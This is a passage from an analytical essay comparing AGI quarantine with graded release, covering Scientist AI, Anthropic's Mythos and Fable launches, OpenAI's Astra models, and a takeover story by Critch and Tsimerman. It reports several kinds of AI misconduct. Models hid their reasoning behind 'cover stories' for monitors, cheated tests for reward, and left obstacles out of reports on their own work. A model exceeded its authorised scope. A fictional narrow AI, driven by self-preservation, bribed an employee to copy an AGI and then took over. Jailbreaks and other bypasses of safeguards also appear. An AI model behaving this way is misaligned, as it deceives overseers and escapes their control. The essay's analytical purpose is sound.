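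Since 2019, developers have mostly taken a different approach, training one general model and directing it to each task. Drexler could reply that a general model with a bounded job still provides a bounded service. That is fair, but the service is narrow only because the general model is restricted to that job.

### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with broad intelligence but no goals, which could affect the world only through its answers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), they argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world before people can lose control of it disastrously, and that taking away any one of these would remove most of the risk. They would also accept some narrow agents,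 such as driving systems, but warn that several of these might collude.

Scientist AI would have two parts. The first proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. The second takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It weights each theory by a standard rule of probability:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × (prior probability of the theory)

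A theory's prior probability falls as the theory gets longer. If each extra bit halves it, and two theories explain the data equally well, one that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. The system then averages the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories end up with equal weight, and the first gives a new drug a 90 per cent chance of harming patients while the second gives it no chance. Ordinary training might settle on the second theory, but averaging the two gives a 45 per cent chance of harm, which should be enough to stop anyone from prescribing the drug.

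No computer can work through every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues expect more compute to bring the approximation closer to the right probabilities and so make the system safer. They admit, though, that researchers had tried such methods only on small problems in particular fields and had not yet shown that they would scale up. Aguirre's cap would hold back a design like this along with the dangerous ones.

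Someone could easily turn the predictor into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A short program could do the same without the person. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too likely to cause harm. But someone who stole the weights could leave out the check. A highly capable Scientist AI without the check would be strong in all three of Aguirre's properties, because he counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it act.

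### Progress since 2025

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The plan was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Bengio had felt desperate three years earlier, but by January 2026 he was convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

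His team published a formal argument for this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). The main idea is never to reward the system in training for what its answers cause. If a predictor says that a bank will fail, customers may panic and prove it right, and a system rewarded for this could learn to cause panics. Scientist AI would be rewarded only for how well its hypotheses explain the data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that serious harm would take coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, which nothing in the training encourages. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is extremely small.

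The argument covers only hidden goals, not misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. Its assumptions also still need to be tested by experiment. LawZero is already working on agentic extensions, so Scientist AI may end up as part of an agent.

Bengio has hopes for his own design, but he still objects to everyone else's. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI.

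### Why not build one and lock it up?

A government could accept all this and still want one confined AGI for study or emergencies. Aguirre objects mainly that its owners, having spent a fortune on it, would be under enormous pressure to use it. Others would be tempted to leak or steal it. He would rather stop before the system exists than build it and then ask whether it is too dangerous, because by then the people deciding would have a financial stake in using it.

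Confining an AGI wouldn't reassure other countries either. Aguirre expects the major powers to react if they think a rival is developing a technology that could give it a decisive advantage. China's government might well worry more about an AGI confined in the United States than about one that anybody could buy.

Bengio and colleagues are more worried about the system itself. An AI on a computer without a network connection can still influence the world through its human operators. An AI with a goal of preserving itself would also have reason to behave well until it could escape, so years of good behaviour in confinement would be weak evidence that it was safe. Drexler's reason for not building AGI agents is simpler. He argues that services can already do anything useful that such an agent could.

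Aguirre also thinks waiting would do little harm. If AGI has some great benefit that tools can't provide, almost everyone can still have it later, whereas a disaster could be permanent. He admits that cures for some diseases would arrive later. "Almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die in the meantime and never benefit. His argument still seems right if the risk of disaster is substantial, since a disaster would prevent the cures too.

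These positions are less absolute than they sound. Aguirre says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, which proposes a single international developer, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help people build superintelligence safely one day.

### Defence and safety research

Someone else may build an AGI anyway, and everyone without one would then need a defence. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI system guarding against an agent must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent will find a way around it. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold and driverless cars could not do this job. Bengio and colleagues argue that the guard can be general and highly capable without being an agent. This could work when a company has the guard check every action its own agent takes. It would be much less useful against a hostile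 agent run by someone else, because nobody would submit that agent's actions for approval. Their proposed guard, Scientist AI, might predict the attack, but people or software would have to respond to it, and people might be too slow.

Safety researchers have a similar problem, because they can learn only so much from weaker models about whether an AGI would deceive its operators or whether a barrier would hold it. Bengio and colleagues describe a test in which developers make an AI system believe that they are about to replace it, to see whether it tries to escape. They say that such experiments need extreme care and a sandbox as systems approach AGI. Anyone who ran that test on an AGI, even briefly, would be operating a study-only quarantine.

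Aguirre would spend the defence budget on what he calls an Apollo project for controllable AI. It would fund security features in chips, mathematical proofs that off switches work, and AI tools that rewrite existing software to make it verifiably secure. These measures would be useful against any attacker and none of them requires an AGI, but they might not be enough against an opponent who had one.

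Refusing to build AGI and quarantining it both depend on keeping everyone else from building it. If someone else does build it, a state with only narrow tools may lack the means to respond that a quarantined AGI would provide. But others could also get AGI by stealing the quarantined system's weights. The case for refusing is therefore strongest if AGI is hard to build from scratch and easy to steal.

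## The case for graded release instead of quarantine

The companies that build the strongest AI models have so far kept developing general systems and have not locked any away permanently. When one of them considers a model too dangerous to sell openly, it first gives the model only to vetted users, then later sells it widely with the dangerous abilities blocked. Under this system of graded access, which of a model's abilities a user gets depends on who they are and what they need.

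Supporters of graded release argue that defenders of computer systems need new AI capabilities before attackers get them, and that some faults in a model show up only when many people use it. They also expect rivals to have an equally capable model within months, so confining one company's model would not protect anyone for long.

No developer has formally declared any of the models in this section to be AGI. Greg Brockman claimed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but only as a personal view, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI uses the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically important tasks. A formal declaration would once have had financial consequences, because an exclusivity clause between OpenAI and its investor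 Microsoft was due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, but Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that those terms disappeared in April 2026. The cases below are therefore evidence about how companies treat dangerous general models. With an AGI, both the danger of releasing it and the revenue lost by not selling it would be greater.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried staged release long before its models could do office work. In February 2019 it said that GPT-2, which generated passages of text, was too dangerous for public release. It still published a small version that month, a medium one in May, a larger one in August and the full model in November, about nine months after the warning, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology*. The article treats the warning more as marketing folklore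 than as a serious safety debate, and notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was OpenAI's vice-president of research at the time.

No disaster followed, which suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger. The delay may still have been sensible, since OpenAI could not have known in February that no disaster would follow, and waiting did very little harm. But OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so it could never have taken a version back. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. They can therefore tighten a filter or withdraw a model after release, which makes graded release much safer.

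### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In an experiment on Firefox, Anthropic's previous best model had turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. The Hindustan Times reports that Mythos Preview did it 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

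Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. This was the weakest of the four degrees of quarantine, in which the model is only withheld from public release. Anthropic still wanted the model to have as many practical effects as possible, provided they were defensive.

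By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic says the bottleneck is now confirming the flaws, reporting them and writing fixes. Until a flaw is fixed, an attacker with a similar model could find it too. The value of a head start therefore depends on how many flaws the partners fix before attackers get such a model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

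On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new ones came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber abilities, and 200 is less than 0.2 per cent of that number. A list of hand-picked partners can't grow fast enough to cover them.

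The restriction also seems to have failed on its first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used leaked knowledge of the company's past practices to guess the model's location. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

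The group reportedly used Mythos, but not for cyberattacks. Using the model is much less serious than copying its weights, because Anthropic could still shut the group out. But the group apparently got in through a contractor's access and a good guess, and a spy agency would have tried harder.

### How Fable 5 blocks dangerous requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was a newer model of the same class, and Anthropic had kept its word in the narrow sense that Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale. It also sold Fable 5's underlying model, with some safeguards removed, to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5, which it described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

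The public version relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask for and what the model produces. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Opus 4.8 cannot reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reported that the older model stepped in during fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, customers got effectively the same performance as Mythos 5.

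Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker and the classifiers step in during 400 of those 10,000 sessions. At least 399 of the 400 interruptions affect honest users. The interruptions are also spread very unevenly, since a biologist might get the older model all day while an accountant never sees it.

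The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards. A minor jailbreak unlocks only the harmless requests inside the margin. A narrow one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty, which pays people to report faults, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

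Anthropic says preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can catch an attacker before the damage spreads, and it keeps all traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose. Even a filter that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would need such monitoring, because an attacker making independent attempts would have a better than even chance of getting one through within 70 tries.

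Blocking whole subjects also blocks much of what makes the model valuable. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without being trained for that task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Medical researchers therefore had to join a vetted programme or use a weaker model.

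The safeguards also hindered outside scrutiny. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers would not submit their private questions because of the 30-day rule. Professional testers could not always tell which model had answered, which is a real drawback if public use is supposed to reveal faults.

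### The suspension in June

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

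The controls lasted from 12 to 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). His statement leaves it unclear whether the government thought the original danger was serious or wanted more control over the release.

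The episode supports the claim that use reveals faults, since people outside Anthropic found a gap almost at once and Anthropic closed it within weeks. It also shows that a company can withdraw a released model as long as it controls the weights. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Withdrawing a model after a few years of use would be harder, because a government that suspended one that hospitals and banks depended on would itself cause an emergency.

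### The 5.1 and 5.2 versions

Anthropic has not held back a new Fable since. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It did the same with the 5.2 versions on 9 November, CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reports.

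Meanwhile, Mythos itself became much easier to access. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it opened a programme through which security professionals can apply for three levels of access. Help Net Security reports that any business on the Claude Enterprise plan can now use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the programme. This restricts a general model to a narrow use, and it is probably the best way so far to help the hundreds of thousands of organisations. Fable did much less for them, because it passed their security questions to an older model.

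Anthropic also relaxed the filters. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says its safeguards are just as robust. The price of a million input tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) fell from $25 for Mythos Preview to $10 for Mythos 5 and $8 for Mythos 5.2.

One new restriction was instead applied during training, when Anthropic limited the 5.2 models' gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. It says the models are about as good at these skills as its cheaper Opus 5.5, and that related abilities such as coding did not suffer. If so, someone who stole the weights would not get the missing skills just by removing a filter. This is closer to designing a model to be narrow, although it covers only a few skills in an otherwise general model.

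### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI has released a model in a similar way, with shorter waits. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. On 3 September OpenAI gave it to a limited group of companies in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity users, and promised it to other paying customers within days. The public version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working attack to prove that a flaw exists. Standart reports that OpenAI planned to relax these limits gradually for vetted specialists. A few days' head start is too short for defenders to fix much, so most of the protection had to come from the refusals.

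OpenAI treated the next version more strictly. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects would not have solved this, because a model can exceed its instructions on a harmless task such as tidying a spreadsheet. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

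GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran an attacker's code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits so much that, by its own account, GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. The new model is also the first OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, the ability to help make AI systems better.

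Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's other results are worse than GPT-6 Astra's. It leaves obstacles out of reports on its own work more often, and it resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and says it is investigating the omissions. Misleading reports seem very similar to part of what was wrong with GPT-6.1, so it is hard to tell how much of September's problem OpenAI had solved by November.

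### How long the waits lasted

Google has adopted the practice too. It showed Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders in late October and put it on general sale on 10 November, according to TecAdmin (2026).

| Model | Restricted from | General release | Time withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | November 2019 | About nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Never, but Fable 5 followed on 9 June | 63 days until Fable 5 |
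| Claude Fable 5, during its suspension | 12 June 2026 | Restored on 1 July | 19 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Never | 1 September and 9 November 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Promised within days | Days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 | Never, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | About seven weeks until GPT-6.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | About two weeks |

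These waits leave out the time a model spends inside the company before anyone announces it. Many Glasswing partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. The table also leaves out research models that developers never meant to sell.

Anthropic has restricted the blocked abilities for longer than the models themselves. By the time it released the 5.2 versions, it had kept the public from freely using Mythos's hacking skills for seven months, whereas it had released nearly everything else after two months.

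### A useful delay or a sales schedule

On one reading of this record, withholding works as a delay. Anthropic used the wait to build safeguards, and in the month before Fable 5's launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. Defenders also made progress. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Help Net Security that each new generation of Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". He added that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures, so there was evidently still plenty to fix.

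A less flattering reading is that commercial pressure ends every quarantine, whether or not the safeguards are ready. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later it announced that it had them. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. Anthropic's head of product management told Nolan that the company released the model then because it had become more confident in the safeguards. Both commercial pressure and greater confidence could explain the timing. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but Anthropic gave customers no hint of that in its statement.

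OpenAI had money at stake as well. It released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, claimed that the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. The timing alone doesn't prove much, because companies this busy are nearly always close to some financial event.

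The Hindustan Times may well be partly right to suspect that the restriction was itself good for business, since scarcity and a frightening reputation help justify a premium price. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic would turn away paying biologists, or why OpenAI would drop GPT-6.1 Astra altogether while competing fiercely for customers. Both companies were under strong commercial pressure, yet it did not override every safety decision.

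The two readings differ most over what a company would do if it could not make a model safe enough to sell. None of these cases tests that, because each time the company had new safeguards or a replacement model within weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. OpenAI withheld it, but had something else to sell after only about seven weeks. A company with an AGI it could not make safe might have to go without selling it for years.

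### What graded release would mean for AGI

A topic filter works when the danger is limited to certain topics. A classifier can usually tell a request to break into a bank's computers from a request to plan a holiday. But many people fear AGI because it could do almost any job, or because its owners could lose control of it. Blocking certain topics would not remove either danger. For example, a model that blocks 5 per cent of sessions can still compete for the work in the other 95 per cent.

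Supporters of graded release could reply that society adapts better to a series of small steps than to one large one, and that a developer can pause when a model misbehaves, as OpenAI did in September. They would treat AGI as another model to release when its safeguards were ready. This is reasonable if each step is small enough to reveal the next problem while it is still manageable. However, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and says that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. If the trend continues, developers will learn less from each test at a time when they need more information.

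Graded release is also nearly the reverse of confining AGI while deploying narrow AI. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their general systems to almost anyone who can pay, and withhold a few specialised abilities.

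## The case that a confined AGI would still change the world outside

If a developer went further than Anthropic or OpenAI has and kept its best general system off the market permanently, its own staff would presumably still use it and act on its answers. Some critics of confinement think this would be enough to defeat the purpose.

### A split world in fiction

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains one of the few descriptions of a split world. Critch studies AI at Berkeley, and Tsimerman is a mathematician at Toronto. They wrote five short stories in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans, because people often ask how AI could cause extinction. They give no probabilities and say that people can prevent all of these outcomes.

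In the story about a split world, AGI means a system that is superhuman in all areas of essential economic work, which is a higher standard than matching skilled people. Companies start to sell such systems in late 2026, and many people feel threatened. A powerful taboo emerges against letting an AGI do anything that affects a person who hasn't agreed to it in advance, so it can't post on social media or operate a robot in the street unless a human approves. Narrow AI has no such limits, and it drives cars, makes films and repairs security holes in websites without waiting for approval. People accept that the border between the two is a judgement call, but think it is still worth drawing.

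Companies and rich individuals then build "AGI facilities", which only people who have consented to deal with AGI may enter or contact. Inside, AGI systems operate robots without direct supervision and also run companies. Where the rules require a human, an employee carries out the AGI's instructions. The instructions are always kind and helpful, but many employees realise that a robot could do their job if it were legal, and they find the work demoralising. Companies run this way do better than those run by people, so humans hand over broader and broader decisions, up to how to make a business profitable.

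The arrangement ends when a narrow AI that makes social media content realises that humans might switch it off. It sends a slightly threatening robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, who copies the AGI for it. The two systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots. They win a war with the help of human supporters and eventually harvest the remaining humans as raw material.

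### Disguise, rubber stamps and a bag of cash

The division between AGI and narrow AI fails in three ways in this story, and they are not equally well supported.

Some operators use AGI in public and pass it off as narrow AI. Critch and Tsimerman sensibly argue that if only narrow AI may act freely, anyone who owns an AGI gains by mislabelling it. They also point out that a disguised AGI can't be obviously superhuman in many fields at once without attracting attention. Real companies would have less need for secrecy. A bank's assistant, for example, is often a general model restricted to banking, and the bank might honestly call it narrow.

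The most convincing part of the story is that employees end up merely carrying out instructions, because competition explains how this happens. Suppose an AGI makes 1,000 decisions a day for a company, and a manager needs an hour to understand each one. The company would need 125 managers working eight-hour days. A rival with five managers would have less than two and a half minutes for each decision, but would save 120 salaries. If the AGI's decisions are usually good, which the story assumes without showing, the careful company has to cut its reviews or lose business to the rival.

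The consent rule doesn't help much here. The employees have agreed to deal with an AGI, but the company's competitors, customers and neighbours haven't, and its decisions affect them too. Critch and Tsimerman tell another, similar story in which politicians all but promise to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend. Parts of the economy measurably improve, and nobody breaks any rules.

The theft scenario is mostly a story, with little argument behind it. An employee might well take a bribe to copy an AGI, since insiders leak secrets even without bribes, as the spies at Los Alamos did. It is much less clear why a narrow AI would offer the bribe. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that systems trained to imitate people may pick up a human-like desire to survive, but they argue for this only briefly. Their social media system also asks a robotics company for a fleet of robots and works out which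 employee it can manipulate. A system that can do all that isn't narrow in any useful sense. Someone has mistaken a general system for a narrow one, which is an accidental version of the same failure as the disguise.

There is very little argument for the war and the extermination. But the case that a confined AGI would change the world doesn't depend on them, because in the story AGI already runs much of the economy before anyone steals it.

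### The debate at Anthropic and OpenAI

Staff at the two companies are now discussing a real version of the AGI facility. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported in Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate. One option is to use new frontier models only inside the company. Another is to stop training new models.

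A developer could also compromise by selling only limited products for business, science and mathematics. The model's answers would still reach every customer who bought one. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026) compares this approach to how OpenAI and Anthropic first deployed their most capable models.

Mills's sources gave two technical reasons for their concern. The first is that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. The second is that researchers have relied on models to write out their reasoning so that monitors can spot trouble, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors.

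If that is right, it is a serious objection to internal use as well as to release, because the company's own engineers would be taking advice from a system whose stated reasons they couldn't trust. The evidence is second-hand, though, and the sources disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed. Mills also reports that the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

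Anthropic's spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That reply doesn't address what OpenAI does with models before releasing them.

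Anthropic's reply is correct, but it also suits a company that sells models. If confining a model doesn't make it safe, the company seems to have little reason to confine it and give up the revenue from selling it. The employees who want to stop training could also use this reply to support their position.

Neither company announced a general halt, as Exame (2026) points out. Two days before Mills's article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. The next day, OpenAI began adding a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT. That model was not one of the systems under debate, and the proposal didn't commit OpenAI to stopping anything.

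### What unreleased models have already produced

The best-known output of an unreleased model is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with an internal version of Claude and published on 20 November 2026.

He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but not that the claim correctly states the Riemann Hypothesis. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained this limit, based on his first announcement.

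The communities around Lean and Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, checked both points within a day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of those programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code, which is a sensible precaution for anything a confined AGI produces, even pure mathematics.

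The verification is strong evidence that the proof is correct, although by early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that no human yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

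Alpöge was a little like the employees in Critch and Tsimerman's story, since he passed on work he couldn't fully explain. But he had steered the research towards a promising approach, and nobody had to trust him or Claude to accept the result.

The proof immediately confirmed many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. A confined model therefore transformed part of mathematics but has so far had little effect on anything else.

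OpenAI had released a much larger batch of results in October. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors. Mathematicians can rely on the verified results at once but have to read the rest. A referee reading one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to read all 722.

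Mathematicians have already shown how to handle this. In September, OpenAI wrote its results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, entirely in Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on related problems, published three results that Lean had verified but held back a fourth because its verification hadn't finished. A guarded facility could likewise release nothing until a checker had verified it.

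### Answers that nobody can check

Such a rule would work well for mathematics and reasonably well for some software. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, but someone still has to write down exactly what the code should do, which is easy for a sorting program and very hard for a social network. A new drug could go through clinical trials, though these take years and detect only the effects that doctors look for.

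The rule would exclude most advice. If an AGI tells a company to merge with a competitor, the directors can check the figures but can't find out what would have happened without the merger. The same is true of advice on interest rates, military strategy or which kind of AI to build next. Asking the AGI to explain its advice might not help, because a system that can produce cover stories could presumably produce a convincing one.

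Checking that an answer is correct also doesn't show that it is harmless. Anyone can verify a working attack on a computer system by running it. A proof that broke the encryption used by banks could be verified in Lean and still cause a disaster. The facility would need people to judge which correct answers were safe to release, and they would have to understand the consequences better than Maynard says anyone yet understands the Riemann proof.

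*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells a television episode about a superintelligent yogurt. The US government leases it the state of Ohio in exchange for advice. The yogurt provides a plan to eliminate the national debt within a year, and warns that the global economy will collapse unless the government follows it exactly. The government makes mistakes, as the yogurt had expected from the start, the economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme power in return for a rescue plan. The original plan may well have been correct, so an expert might have approved it. But the danger came from what the government would do with the plan, which no one was checking.

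### Claude's part in Anthropic's research

A confined AGI would probably affect the outside world most through the systems its developer builds next. Anthropic already uses an unreleased model in this way. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than Mythos, and had no plans to release it. Staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to sell.

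So for ordinary commercial reasons, Model 2 was already under the second degree of quarantine, in which only the developer uses the model. The code it wrote presumably went into Anthropic's products. If any data it generated was used to train later models, customers who never used Model 2 may still be using models it helped shape.

This influence is hard to measure. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the changes to its core codebase, but that figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

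Anthropic tried to measure that more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It found that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though humans still supervised the work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they might overrate or underrate the contribution of a closely related model. The figure also doesn't separate released Claude models from unreleased ones, so it doesn't measure Model 2's influence. But the rise is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the ratings.

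Suppose a confined AGI led a quarter of the research at a company that sold only narrow AI. Engineers could test whether the company's fraud detector caught fraud, but they would find it much harder to rule out a hidden flaw that appeared only under rare conditions, especially if the AGI had also written the tests. A risk document from Anthropic describes this kind of threat, in which powerful organisations might rely on AI models so heavily, for example to write critical code, that the models could exploit that reliance. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

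By August it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. This is a particular problem for an internal-only policy, because without customers or outside testers, the developer's own tests are nearly the only evidence about the model.

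### Power in few hands

A confined AGI might influence people too much. It could also be a concern if it did exactly what its owners wanted, because there would be very few of them.

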